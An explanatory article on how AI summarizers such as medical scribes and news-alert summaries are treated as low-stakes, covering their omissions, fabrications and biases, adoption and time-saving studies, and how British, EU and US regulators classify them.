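# AI summaries treated as low-stakes where their errors have serious consequences

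## What AI summaries are and why they are treated as low-stakes

An AI summary is a shortened version of a source, written by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The source may be a conversation, a patient's record, a bundle of legal documents or a news article. Companies now sell summarizing products to hospitals, councils, law firms and publishers. The company that makes or sells such a product is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. Deployers often regard summarizing as clerical work, in which mistakes do little harm and somebody will correct them. They are right in some settings, but in others people read the summary instead of the source, and a wrong line can change a diagnosis, a care plan or a court's view of a case.

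### How a language model writes a summary

Older summarizing programs were extractive. They scored every sentence in a document, for instance by counting how many of the document's most frequent words it contained, and copied out the sentences that scored highest. The result was often choppy, and a sentence could mislead without the ones around it. But every sentence in the summary came from the source, so a reader who doubted one could search for it there.

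A language model writes new sentences. It takes in the source together with an instruction, such as a request for a clinical note under standard headings, and then produces the summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For a source x and a summary made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole summary is

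P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The source therefore influences every word, and training makes words that agree with it much more probable, so most of what these systems write is faithful. However, the probabilities also reflect how texts of that kind usually run. Clinical notes usually report an examination, so a sentence about clear lungs is likely whether or not anyone listened to the patient's chest. Generating the text does not involve checking finished sentences against the source, although a provider can add a separate check afterwards.

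The model selects what to include in the same process. Its instruction, template and training determine what it leaves out, and the reader's particular need has no influence unless someone has put it into the instruction.

### One consultation, from audio to record

The AI scribe is the most closely studied product of this type. It listens to a consultation or interview and drafts the note. British health bodies call it ambient voice technology. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) traces it back to much older speech-recognition transcription software. The newer products capture the whole conversation and produce a draft for the clinician to review, revise and approve.

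Suppose a woman tells her general practitioner (GP) that her chest feels tight on the stairs and that she did not take the aspirin another doctor suggested. Her mother adds that she sleeps badly.

The scribe first records the audio. Noise and people talking over one another can spoil the recording, and it doesn't capture anything the doctor sees but does not say aloud, such as a wince.

Speech recognition then turns the audio into a transcript and labels the speakers. The software can mishear a drug's name, miss the word "not" or attribute the mother's words to the daughter. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems work less reliably with accented or non-native speech and with several speakers. Of the 141 scribe users among the British GPs surveyed, 38% said that consultations with several people in the room produced more errors.

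Next the language model writes the draft note from the transcript. It can leave out the tightness on the stairs, add an examination that never happened, or turn a doctor's "possibly" into a diagnosis. It also repeats the transcript's mistakes, so a note can match the transcript and still be wrong. Long and complicated histories raise the risk, and 35% of the users Blease and colleagues surveyed named them as a source of errors.

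The doctor now reads the draft, corrects it and approves it. This step is human review, in which a person checks the summary before anyone files it, sends it or acts on it. A hurried reader can miss an error, and if the deployer has not kept the recording, the doctor has only memory to check against. The note then goes into the patient's record, where it may be used to write a referral letter or justify a bill. The specialist who reads it next month was not in the room and will take it as the account of what happened.

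Three kinds of error can come out of this process.

An *omission* is something in the source that the reader needed and the summary leaves out, such as the tightness on the stairs.

A *fabrication* is a statement with no basis in the source. Many studies call it a hallucination. Social workers told researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that they had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts in AI-written documents, as Parker (2026) recounts in *Scribe and prejudice?*

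A *distortion* draws on the source but changes its meaning. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) cites clinicians' reports of scribes that confused "did" with "did not", an error that would put the woman on aspirin.

Any of the three may be trivial. An error is *consequential* when it changes, or could easily change, what someone decides, what someone receives or what a record holds about them. The same error can be harmless in one document and consequential in another, depending on who reads it and why.

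### Where organisations use them

Medicine has the best figures. By June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals that keep their records on software from Epic, the country's largest supplier, belonged to health systems that had adopted an AI scribe or were installing one, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). Among individual doctors the share is lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians said they used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes. Another question concerned summaries of a patient's existing chart, and there the figure had risen from 12% in 2024 to 28%. (The survey's much-quoted 81% counts physicians who are merely aware of an AI tool in their practice along with those who use one.)

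People who have access to AI summary tools also do not always use them. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that one large academic health system gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to a scribe on a single day in January 2025, and that ten weeks later it was used for 20.1% of visit notes.

Estimates of scribe use among British GPs vary widely. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 GPs were using one, while Blease and colleagues found 14% of 1,003 in August 2025. The first sample was younger and more male than the GP workforce in England, and the second came from volunteers on an online network for doctors, so neither gives a reliable national rate. In social care, Parker reports that 85 UK local authorities were using the same transcription tool in 2025.

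The use of AI summaries is harder to count elsewhere. Meeting software drafts minutes and lists of action points, law firms condense case files and contracts, and publishers and phone makers shorten news stories into a few lines. Summarizing often comes as a new feature in a program the organisation already has, and staff can switch it on without telling anyone. Parker describes such "shadow use" of general-purpose tools in social work.

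### What deployers gain

Paperwork takes up much of professionals' working time. Parker reports that British social workers spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they serve, and American physicians spend more than two hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care. A tool that shortens this work is valuable. There is fairly good evidence that AI scribes do so, though they save less time than their marketing suggests.

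The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), was observational. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom received a scribe, and compared changes in adopters' working time with changes among colleagues without one. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours with patients, a cut of about a tenth, and saw roughly one extra patient every two weeks. Their work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly. Clinicians at four of the five centres had opted in, so the adopters may have been people who were well suited to using a scribe.

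Randomised trials remove that doubt, and their results are of a similar size. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports on 238 physicians assigned to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. One scribe, Nabla, cut note-writing time by 9.5% relative to the control group, while the other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no significant difference. In a University of Wisconsin trial, 66 practitioners received a scribe in three waves, in random order. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) puts the saving at 0.34 hours a day, or about 20 minutes.

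The effect on burnout looks larger. In the Wisconsin trial, 56.1% of practitioners had high work exhaustion without the scribe and 35.4% with it, although professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to Consultant360's summary of the published trial. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after comparison of 263 clinicians in six US health systems, found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) tested two products with 160 volunteers and found that burnout scores improved with both, but they had no group working without a scribe. The 2026 meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the certainty of this evidence as limited, partly because two products dominate the research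 and the results vary so much that a new deployment might bring no benefit.

Twenty minutes a day can hardly explain so large a change in how clinicians feel, a point Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-centre study, made in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. One reason for the change may be that doctors no longer have to type while listening. Patients interviewed by the Wisconsin team found their clinicians more present and attentive. An evaluation for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, covering more than 17,000 encounters, reported that clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients and that appointments were 8.2% shorter. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) argues that scribes take away moments in which doctors do their thinking, but it does not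 dispute those figures.

A tired doctor typing up the afternoon's patients from memory also forgets things and gets them wrong, so an AI summary shouldn't be compared with a perfect note. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 55% of users rated the scribe's notes as better than standard documentation. It is still unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians, according to *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, a 2026 study by Healthwatch, the patients' champion for England.

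Most of these studies measured time and survey scores. In a 2025 review of the field, Leung and colleagues described the impact on clinical outcomes and patient safety as a major unexamined area. A deployer who treats the benefits as settled and the risk as small is therefore judging the risk mostly by argument rather than evidence.

### The argument for calling them low-stakes

A use of AI is low-stakes when people expect its errors to do little harm, or expect someone to find and correct them before they do. Deployers seldom write out why summaries belong in that class, but the reasoning shows in how people talk about them. One GP told Blease and colleagues that there was no need to ask patients for consent "because it is just a scribing tool", no different from a Dictaphone. Research papers present scribes as a remedy for "administrative burden", and some official guidance also uses the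 word "administrative" for the task. Put together, the reasoning has four premises:

1. A summary only restates its source. It adds no facts and no judgement of its own.
2. Errors are rare.
3. A summary decides nothing. The doctor, the social worker or the judge decides, so an error in the summary stays contained there.
4. A person checks the summary before anyone relies on it.

People who see AI summaries as low-stakes therefore conclude that light testing is enough, meaning a short pilot and a survey of whether staff like the tool, with no systematic count of its errors. Practice in British social care is close to this. Parker found local authorities moving quickly through light-touch pilots and sometimes pared-down procurement, though she attributes this to tight resources as much as to any belief that the tools are harmless.

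Each of the premises has some basis. Most sentences in most AI summaries restate the source. About half of the GP users in the survey by Blease and colleagues rated the errors they met as insignificant or minor. Scribes do not prescribe drugs or remove children from their families, and professionals do correct drafts. The premises also support one another. If errors are rare, an occasional lapse in checking matters little, and if checking is thorough, a deployer can tolerate more errors in the draft. Because the premises depend on one another in this way, the argument is weaker than it looks when several of them are only partly true. Moderately frequent errors, a reviewer who misses some of them and a reader who acts on the text are together enough to cause harm, even if no premise is completely false.

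Whether the premises hold also depends on how the summary is used. All four may hold for the minutes of a weekly team meeting, where everyone present remembers what they agreed and a wrong action point comes to light within days. But in an assessment of a child at risk, the people who later read the summary may never have met the family. The public already distinguishes between uses. In the poll that Healthwatch commissioned in April 2026, 48% of adults were comfortable with an AI scribe at a routine health check, and 23% were comfortable with one when the subject was domestic abuse. Comfort doesn't measure accuracy, but audits, experiments and documented cases can test each premise directly, beginning with the assumption that a summarizer is an administrative tool.

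## How regulators decide whether a summarizer is low-risk

Three tests for whether a summarizer is low-stakes often give different results. A *purpose test* is based on the use for which the provider sells the product, a *consequence test* on the harm that the worst plausible error would do, and a *correction test* on whether people will find and repair errors before the harm adds up. Suppose a provider sells an AI scribe purely for note-taking, and one of its notes leaves out a penicillin allergy. The scribe passes the purpose test because the provider makes no medical claims for it, but it fails the consequence test because the next doctor may prescribe penicillin. If nobody opens the note until the patient needs an antibiotic, it also fails the correction test.

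Regulators rely heavily on a summarizer's intended purpose because they can read its label and advertising before anyone has used it. The consequences of an error, by contrast, depend on where the deployer uses the product, and the chance that someone corrects the error depends on what happens to each summary afterwards, which the provider may never learn.

### Low stakes as a question of correction

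The correction test comes from research on AI safety. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) gives it a precise form, in which the stakes are low when no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. Only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters, and that period must be much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The system may do badly for a while when its circumstances change, but developers retrain it before the losses become serious.

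The formal version concerns a system that produces T outputs, one after another. Let U[t](y) be the expected value of how things turn out if the system gives output y at step t and behaves as people want from then on. Let ρ be a limit on how far that value can differ between one possible output and another, so that ρ is the most a single bad output can cost. Let k be the delay in learning: developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it has to act at step t + k. The low-stakes goal is for the system's total value to fall short of a well-behaved system's by no more than the order of

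ρ × k × √T.

The total shortfall grows with T, but the average shortfall per output is on the order of ρk/√T, which shrinks the longer the system runs. This is reassuring only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Christiano was writing about training powerful AI systems, but both quantities also apply to a summarizer. Here ρ is the harm from the worst single summary, and k is roughly the number of summaries that go out before somebody notices a fault and fixes the system. U[t] also includes an output's later consequences. If a provider fixes an AI scribe within a week but the faulty notes stay in patients' records, k is small but ρ is still large.

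The minutes of a weekly team meeting easily pass this test. A medical record is harder to classify because it contains both notes about colds and notes about drug allergies. Most individual notes probably matter little. But a wrong allergy, dose or diagnosis can go unread for years and then harm the patient through a single prescription, and nobody rereads old notes when the model improves. The record as a whole therefore fails the test, although a hospital could reasonably argue that particular kinds of note pass.

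Asylum files are a clearer example of a use that isn't low-risk. If a model's summary of an interview gives the wrong year for an arrest, the applicant may seem to have changed their story. An official who relies on the summary may then refuse the claim, which can send the applicant back to danger, however good the ministry's summaries are on average. An appeal may expose the error, but only if somebody compares the summary with the interview, and an applicant who has already been removed from the country is badly placed to point out the mistake.

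Individually harmless errors can also do harm when they add up. Christiano warns that a situation may deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people cannot understand what the system is doing. For example, an AI scribe might regularly turn "I mostly remember my tablets" into "takes medication as prescribed". Few of those notes would hurt anyone, and a doctor checking one might let it pass. But across a million notes, the records would overstate how closely patients follow their treatment, and only someone who compared a large sample with the recordings would find out.

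### The British reversal

British regulators have had to decide whether summarizing a consultation makes an AI scribe a medical device. British law defines a medical device as an instrument, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Devices fall into four classes by risk. Manufacturers of Class I devices normally declare their own compliance, while devices in Class IIa and above need a certificate from an outside body. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces these rules.

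The law firm Bristows, in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, traces the confusion to February 2025, when the MHRA published ambiguous guidance on digital mental health products. In April 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service there, advised organisations buying scribes that a product that only produced a transcript was "likely not" a medical device, but one that used generative AI to summarize "likely would qualify as a medical device". The trade outlet HTN quotes both phrases in *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025).

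By June, NHS England had tightened its wording to require at least Class I status for any scribe that summarized consultations, according to a notice from SSLMCs, the committees that represent GPs in Surrey and Sussex. Mind the Product reported in *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* that NHS England had learned clinicians were widely using non-compliant products, some on free trials. In October, NHS England's notice *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) made Class I status a condition for joining a planned national list of suppliers.

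*Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of AI scribes marketed in the UK in November 2025, identified 118 products, only nine of which were explicitly described as Class I devices.

On 29 July 2026, the MHRA decided in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that an AI scribe that solely summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. The chief executive of the MHRA and a director of NHS England informed hospitals the same day in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). In version 3 of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England no longer takes a view on which scribes are devices.

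The law stayed the same, but suppliers who had needed Class I registration to get on the NHS list no longer did if their product only summarized. People disagree about how much this changed, though their accounts are compatible. Another law firm, Mills & Reeve, in *AVT* (2026), calls the guidance a clarification of how the MHRA applies existing rules. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the guidance and wrote in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) that device status for these tools was "always a cautionary, interim position". The Royal College of Physicians, which represents hospital doctors, describes a departure from previous NHS guidance.

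### Identical products with different classifications

The MHRA illustrates its position with nine invented products, two of which show how the purpose test works. In example 2, a scribe summarizes a conversation between a clinician and a patient. The clinician reviews and edits the summary before it enters the record, and the manufacturer does not intend the product to offer suggestions or add information beyond what they discussed. The MHRA regards this as help with an administrative task, so the product is not a medical device.

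The MHRA describes the scribe in example 7 as "identical in function", but its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". That claim gives the scribe a medical purpose, so it is a medical device.

A sentence on a website can therefore bring a product under regulation. A diagnostic device belongs in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", and a manufacturer's claim that it supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks is enough to meet that description. The MHRA does not assign a class to the product in example 7. But on a natural reading of the rule, a promise to guide diagnosis could move a scribe from no device regulation to certification by an outside body, even though its software and its errors stay the same.

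Example 5 is harder to call an administrative task. The product drafts a discharge summary or letter, and it may draw on the patient's electronic record as well as the conversation. A discharge summary tells the patient's GP what happened in hospital and what should happen next, so if it omits a change of medicine, the patient can be harmed at home. The MHRA still classes the product as an administrative tool, because it presents existing information in a draft for a clinician to check and recommends nothing new.

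The MHRA looks at whether a summarizer adds information, and this test can miss serious omissions. A program that drafts a discharge summary from a long record has to leave most of the record out, and much of its work is choosing what the GP needs. If it fails to mention that a blood thinner was stopped, it has not recommended or derived anything and still matches its stated purpose, but the omission may be the most dangerous error it could have made.

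The MHRA's decision to treat summarizing as administrative also depends a good deal on the separate assumption that a clinician checks the result. A clinician does so in all five of its examples of products that are not devices. Example 8, which is a device, saves transcripts to the record without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them. Bristows infers that a scribe that only filed its summaries without review would probably be a device too, though the MHRA does not say so directly.

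### The case for a purpose test

Judging a summarizer by its purpose has real advantages. A provider can work out before launch which rules apply, and a hospital can check the answer against the provider's published claims. A test based on possible consequences would be much harder to limit, because almost any text can influence a medical decision. The MHRA gives the example of software that summarizes a meeting between clinical experts. The summary may be valuable to someone making a clinical decision, but recording a meeting is not in itself a medical purpose. If usefulness to a clinician were enough, word processors, email and digital textbooks could also count as medical devices.

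techUK argues that setting the same requirements for an AI scribe and an algorithm that reads diagnostic images would be neither proportionate nor coherent. That is a fair point about the burden of full device regulation, but NHS England had required only Class I, the lighter class that British law already had for low-risk devices.

The MHRA does not accept a disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the provider makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in sales presentations. In Example 6, a manufacturer describes its scribe as administrative, but the scribe has an option to generate "insights" with suggested diagnoses. The MHRA treats it as a medical device despite the on-screen warning. Manufacturers must reconsider whether a product is a device each time they change it, and they should consider what a reasonable user would expect from its design and presentation.

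Class I status may have given patients little protection. ABHI, the trade association for medical device makers, told the MHRA that enforcement had been "especially low-visibility" for self-certified devices. In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop with people from industry, the NHS, universities and patient groups, some of whom worried that companies were passing off self-certification as a mark of quality. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports their views, which are not agency policy. A hospital that bought a Class I scribe in 2025 had the manufacturer's word that the scribe met the rules, but no independent finding that its summaries were accurate.

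### What a purpose test leaves out

The Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products may face different rules because of how companies market them rather than how they work. It also disputes that summarizing is clerical work. An AI scribe identifies and ranks information and selects what is important enough to include, so the College calls these tools "inference machines". When a summary informs a diagnosis or treatment, the College finds it hard to deny that the software provides decision support "in all but name".

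The College is right about function, as examples 2 and 7 show, but it is less obvious that every AI scribe should therefore be classed as a medical device. A junior doctor writing up a ward round also chooses what to include, as does a medical secretary condensing a letter. Summarizing involves judgement because it requires selection, but a regulator still has to decide how much judgement, with what consequences, needs its attention.

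Participants in the MHRA's workshop distinguished errors about allergies from other summarizing errors. They also noted that a low error rate measured before launch can still put many patients at risk once a product is widely used. If, hypothetically, one note in a thousand contained a consequential error, a health service that produced ten million notes a year would file ten thousand notes with such errors. The participants favoured classifying products by the risk their outputs pose to patients' health, which could put two uses of the same AI scribe in different classes.

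Such a test also has a weakness, because a regulator would have to foresee how each deployer would use the product. A provider may not know whether a customer will use it for routine follow-up notes or records of psychiatric emergencies. Device law regulates providers, but much of the risk depends on the deployer's choices.

The purpose test also creates a gap in enforcement. The MHRA expects manufacturers to design their products to reduce the risk of fabrications, and calls warnings the lowest level of protection. But as Bristows points out, the agency has no jurisdiction over software that is not a medical device. The firm suggests two indirect routes. The MHRA might treat a failure to limit what a product can do as an implied medical claim, or the failure might breach a separate NHS safety standard and so stop the provider from selling to the health service. Manufacturers of medical devices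 must monitor their products after sale and report the harm they do, and neither route resembles that duty.

BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports complaints from doctors and patient advocates that the decision leaves clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. One technical worry was "lossy compression", in which the software discards sound it classifies as inessential before it makes the transcript. A clinician who compares the note with the transcript cannot see what was discarded. The College adds that responsibility for harm will now fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals.

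"Not a medical device" means that a product has no medical purpose under the regulations. These objections count most against reading it as a finding that errors in the product's summaries do little harm, a reading the MHRA does not endorse. The agency's guidance does not cover the safe use of such products. In the joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA ask hospital boards to make sure users review every output, staff know how to report incidents and somebody monitors the risks. NHS England separately advises deployers to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A hospital that tested a product only lightly because of its classification would be ignoring the advice that came with it.

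No one in the health service has established that the risk is small. On 6 August 2026, eight days after the MHRA published its guidance, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body announced an inquiry into AI scribes in hospitals because, as Mills & Reeve puts it, the scribes' effects on patient safety "are not fully understood". The investigations body expects to report in summer 2027.

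The legal distinction between medical devices and other software may change. In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended updating the definition of a medical device and dealing with the known limits of self-declared Class I status, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October, in its *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). This does not by itself bring summarizers back under device law, and the commission also wants a proportionate approach to low-risk products.

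### The European Union and influence on decisions

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, unless an exemption applies. These uses include helping courts research and interpret facts and law, helping officials examine asylum and visa applications, and assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them, but these duties had not begun to apply by December 2026.

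Article 6(3) contains the exemptions. They are for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act describes four kinds of task that can qualify:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a draft;
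- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a task preparatory to an assessment, such as indexing a file or translating documents.

No exemption is available to a system that profiles individuals, and a provider that relies on one must document its reasoning.

Summarizing fits awkwardly into this list. A provider could describe a summary of an asylum interview as preparatory because the official makes the assessment afterwards, but a summary may replace the documents, whereas an index directs readers to them. If the official reads two pages instead of sixty, anything those two pages omit plays no part in the decision. The same product could have little influence in an office where staff read the whole file and use the summary to navigate it. The Article 6(3) test, whether the output materially influences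 the outcome, is therefore better than the British one, but the answer depends on working habits that the provider does not control.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not change a system's classification, even if an official always makes the final decision. In Britain, by contrast, a clinician's review helps a summarizer qualify as administrative. The European approach makes more sense if reviewers are unreliable, because it does not assume that oversight will work.

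AI medical scribes also come under EU medical device law. Bristows reports that the EU has issued no definitive guidance on them, despite long-standing rumours that a committee is considering a case referred by Norway. Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules, so the MHRA's guidance does not apply there.

### The United States

American device law considers both a tool's purpose and its risk. Even when a tool meets the definition of a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can choose not to enforce the requirements if it judges the risk to be low. It then does not expect the manufacturer to register the product or apply for review before sale (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

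Congress set conditions in 2016 under which some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device. HIT Consultant (2025) summarizes them as four criteria: the software does not analyse images or signals, it uses existing medical information from the patient's record, it supports the clinician's final decision without replacing it, and the clinician can independently review and understand its recommendations. Software that fails any of these may come under FDA oversight.

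A tool that condenses a patient's chart for a doctor seems to meet the first three conditions easily. Independent review is harder for a summary to meet. A doctor can check a stated diagnosis by opening the laboratory result behind it. But to discover that the summary left out an earlier bad reaction to an anaesthetic, the doctor would have to search the chart, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

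In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office set a different test for the federal government's own use of AI. A system is "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. This comes closer to judging a system by its consequences, and it does not require the system to make the decision itself. If a benefits officer refuses a claim after reading only an AI summary of the file, the summary is almost certainly a principal basis for the refusal. The same software would probably fall outside the definition if the officer had read the file and used the summary to draft a covering note.

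## Whether a summary only restates its source

The first premise of the low-stakes argument is that a summary only restates its source, and the MHRA's view of summarizing as administrative rests partly on the same idea. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a local newspaper prints this report:

> Northfield Water tested the tap water in 400 homes in March and found lead above the legal limit in three of them. All three had lead pipes laid before 1970. The company has replaced those pipes, and the water in the three homes now meets the standard. Another 2,000 homes in the town have lead pipes of the same age, and the company has not tested them. The council advises people in those homes not to use tap water for babies' bottles. Further results are due in June.

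A program shortens it to two sentences:

> Northfield Water tested 400 homes and found lead above the legal limit in three. It has replaced the pipes there, and the water now meets the standard.

Both sentences are true and consistent with the article. But a mother in one of the 2,000 untested homes would conclude that the problem was small and is over, and she would keep filling bottles from the tap. Readers expect a summary to include what matters most, so if it doesn't mention the other homes, they assume those homes are fine.

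A second summary might read, "Some 2,000 Northfield homes have old lead pipes, and nobody has tested their water." This is also true, but it would frighten people who aren't told that 397 of the 400 tested homes passed. Both summaries restate the article, yet they would lead the same reader to do different things.

Two simple ratios separate what an accuracy check measures from what this reader needed:

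support = claims in the summary that the source backs ÷ all claims in the summary

coverage = facts the reader needs that the summary includes ÷ all facts the reader needs

The two-sentence summary has a support of 100%, but its coverage depends on the reader. An investor wants to know how many homes failed and whether the company repaired them, and the summary includes both facts. The mother needs to know about the untested homes, the advice on bottles and the June results, all of which it omits. Anyone with both texts can work out the support, but working out the coverage also requires a judgement about what the reader needs, because the article doesn't list it. If the deployer's instruction doesn't settle that judgement, the model's training does.

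Human editors must choose what to include, and sometimes choose badly, so human summaries do not simply restate their sources either. An AI summary can also make claims that its source does not support, and some well-known cases involved news alerts.

### Apple's news alerts

Short AI news summaries have become common. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that an average of 20% of people surveyed in nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the previous week.

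An optional feature on Apple's newest iPhones produced even shorter summaries, condensing a group of notifications into a line or so of text. In December 2024 some users received a summary alert that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. He had not, but the alert appeared under the BBC's logo as if the BBC had reported it.

Other false alerts followed the same pattern. Willison (2024) describes one that turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested". Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports another, which announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before it took place. SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* lists among the errors a January summary of *Washington Post*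 alerts that began "Pete Hegseth fired".

The Netanyahu case shows why headlines are hard to shorten. Most articles contain background and repetition that a summarizer can safely drop. A headline has neither, and nearly every word affects its meaning, so a summary that drops "warrant" reports an event that hadn't happened. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* also notes how little text the feature has to work with, and argues that Apple could solve the problem only by giving the model access to the articles behind the alerts. The model is also small, with about three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), because it runs on the phone itself.

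The BBC complained in December. Apple replied in January, promising an update that would make clear when AI had written a summary. Publishers and press groups thought a label was not enough, and in mid-January Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps. It kept the feature for other apps and put those summaries in italics. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted news summaries to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No newsroom meets that standard either. The BBC had a stronger complaint, that its name appeared on mistakes made by Apple's software.

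News summaries returned in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's next operating system. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) says that Apple had improved them, that users could choose which categories of app to summarize, and that each news summary carried a label. Apple also directly contradicted the premise that a summary only restates its source, in a red warning that came with the option for news. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes the warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information."

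Testers soon found odd results, and heise online quotes one summary of five alerts that ended with the words "smell and age intelligence". But the complaints seem to have died down once Apple had released iOS 26 to everybody. A month later, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* found no reports of new controversies. Its writer used to notice about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps and could not remember any since the feature came back.

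That is encouraging but weak evidence. People noticed the error in the Mangione alert because millions were following the story, but a reader who sees a false summary of a planning dispute has little reason to doubt it.

*On-Device Foundational Biases*, published in February 2026 by the non-profit organisation AI Forensics, looked for errors that users would be less likely to spot. It tested the model behind Apple's summaries through the interface that Apple provides for outside developers. The researchers wrote 200 fictitious news stories and varied only the main character's ethnicity. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the summaries mentioned the person's ethnicity in 53% of cases when the person was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian. Each of those summaries could be accurate, but they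 mentioned ethnicity more often for some groups than for others, a bias that shows only when someone compares thousands of summaries.

In another part of the test, the model added information. The researchers wrote more than 70,000 short scenes with two people in different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would have kept the pronoun ambiguous, but the model assigned it to one person in 77% of cases, and about two thirds of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In 900 further scenes about other social differences, it made an unfounded connection 15% of the time. One text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and did not specify which of them had tested positive. The model's summary attributed the positive result to the gay client.

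The researchers designed these scenes to be ambiguous, so the percentages do not measure how often a phone's owner would see such an error. The errors are avoidable to some degree, since Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third of the size, made unfounded connections in 6% of the same scenes.

### Answers to questions about the news

A model writing a notification summary is given the text to summarize, but a chatbot answering a question about the news often has to find the articles first. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested how chatbots answer such questions.

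The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to each assistant. Audiences had really asked these questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", and the broadcasters added a request to use their own reporting where possible. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and opinions the assistant had added.

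They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a problem of any size in 81%. Sourcing problems were the most common: 31% of answers made claims that the cited page did not support, gave no sources, or had a similar fault. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and significant problems with missing context affected 14%.

These error rates are for answers to questions, not for summaries of a supplied article. Many of these errors could not occur in such a summary. In late May 2025, for example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that Francis was the pope, although he had died in April. An assistant summarizing an article about his successor would have had the correct name in the text. Gemini also raised the overall rate considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. The four assistants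 had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

Some of the errors do bear on the first premise, because the assistant found a relevant source and then misstated it. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs punished the two countries for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. A Spanish source suggested that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked preparation, but ChatGPT reported that he lacked experience.

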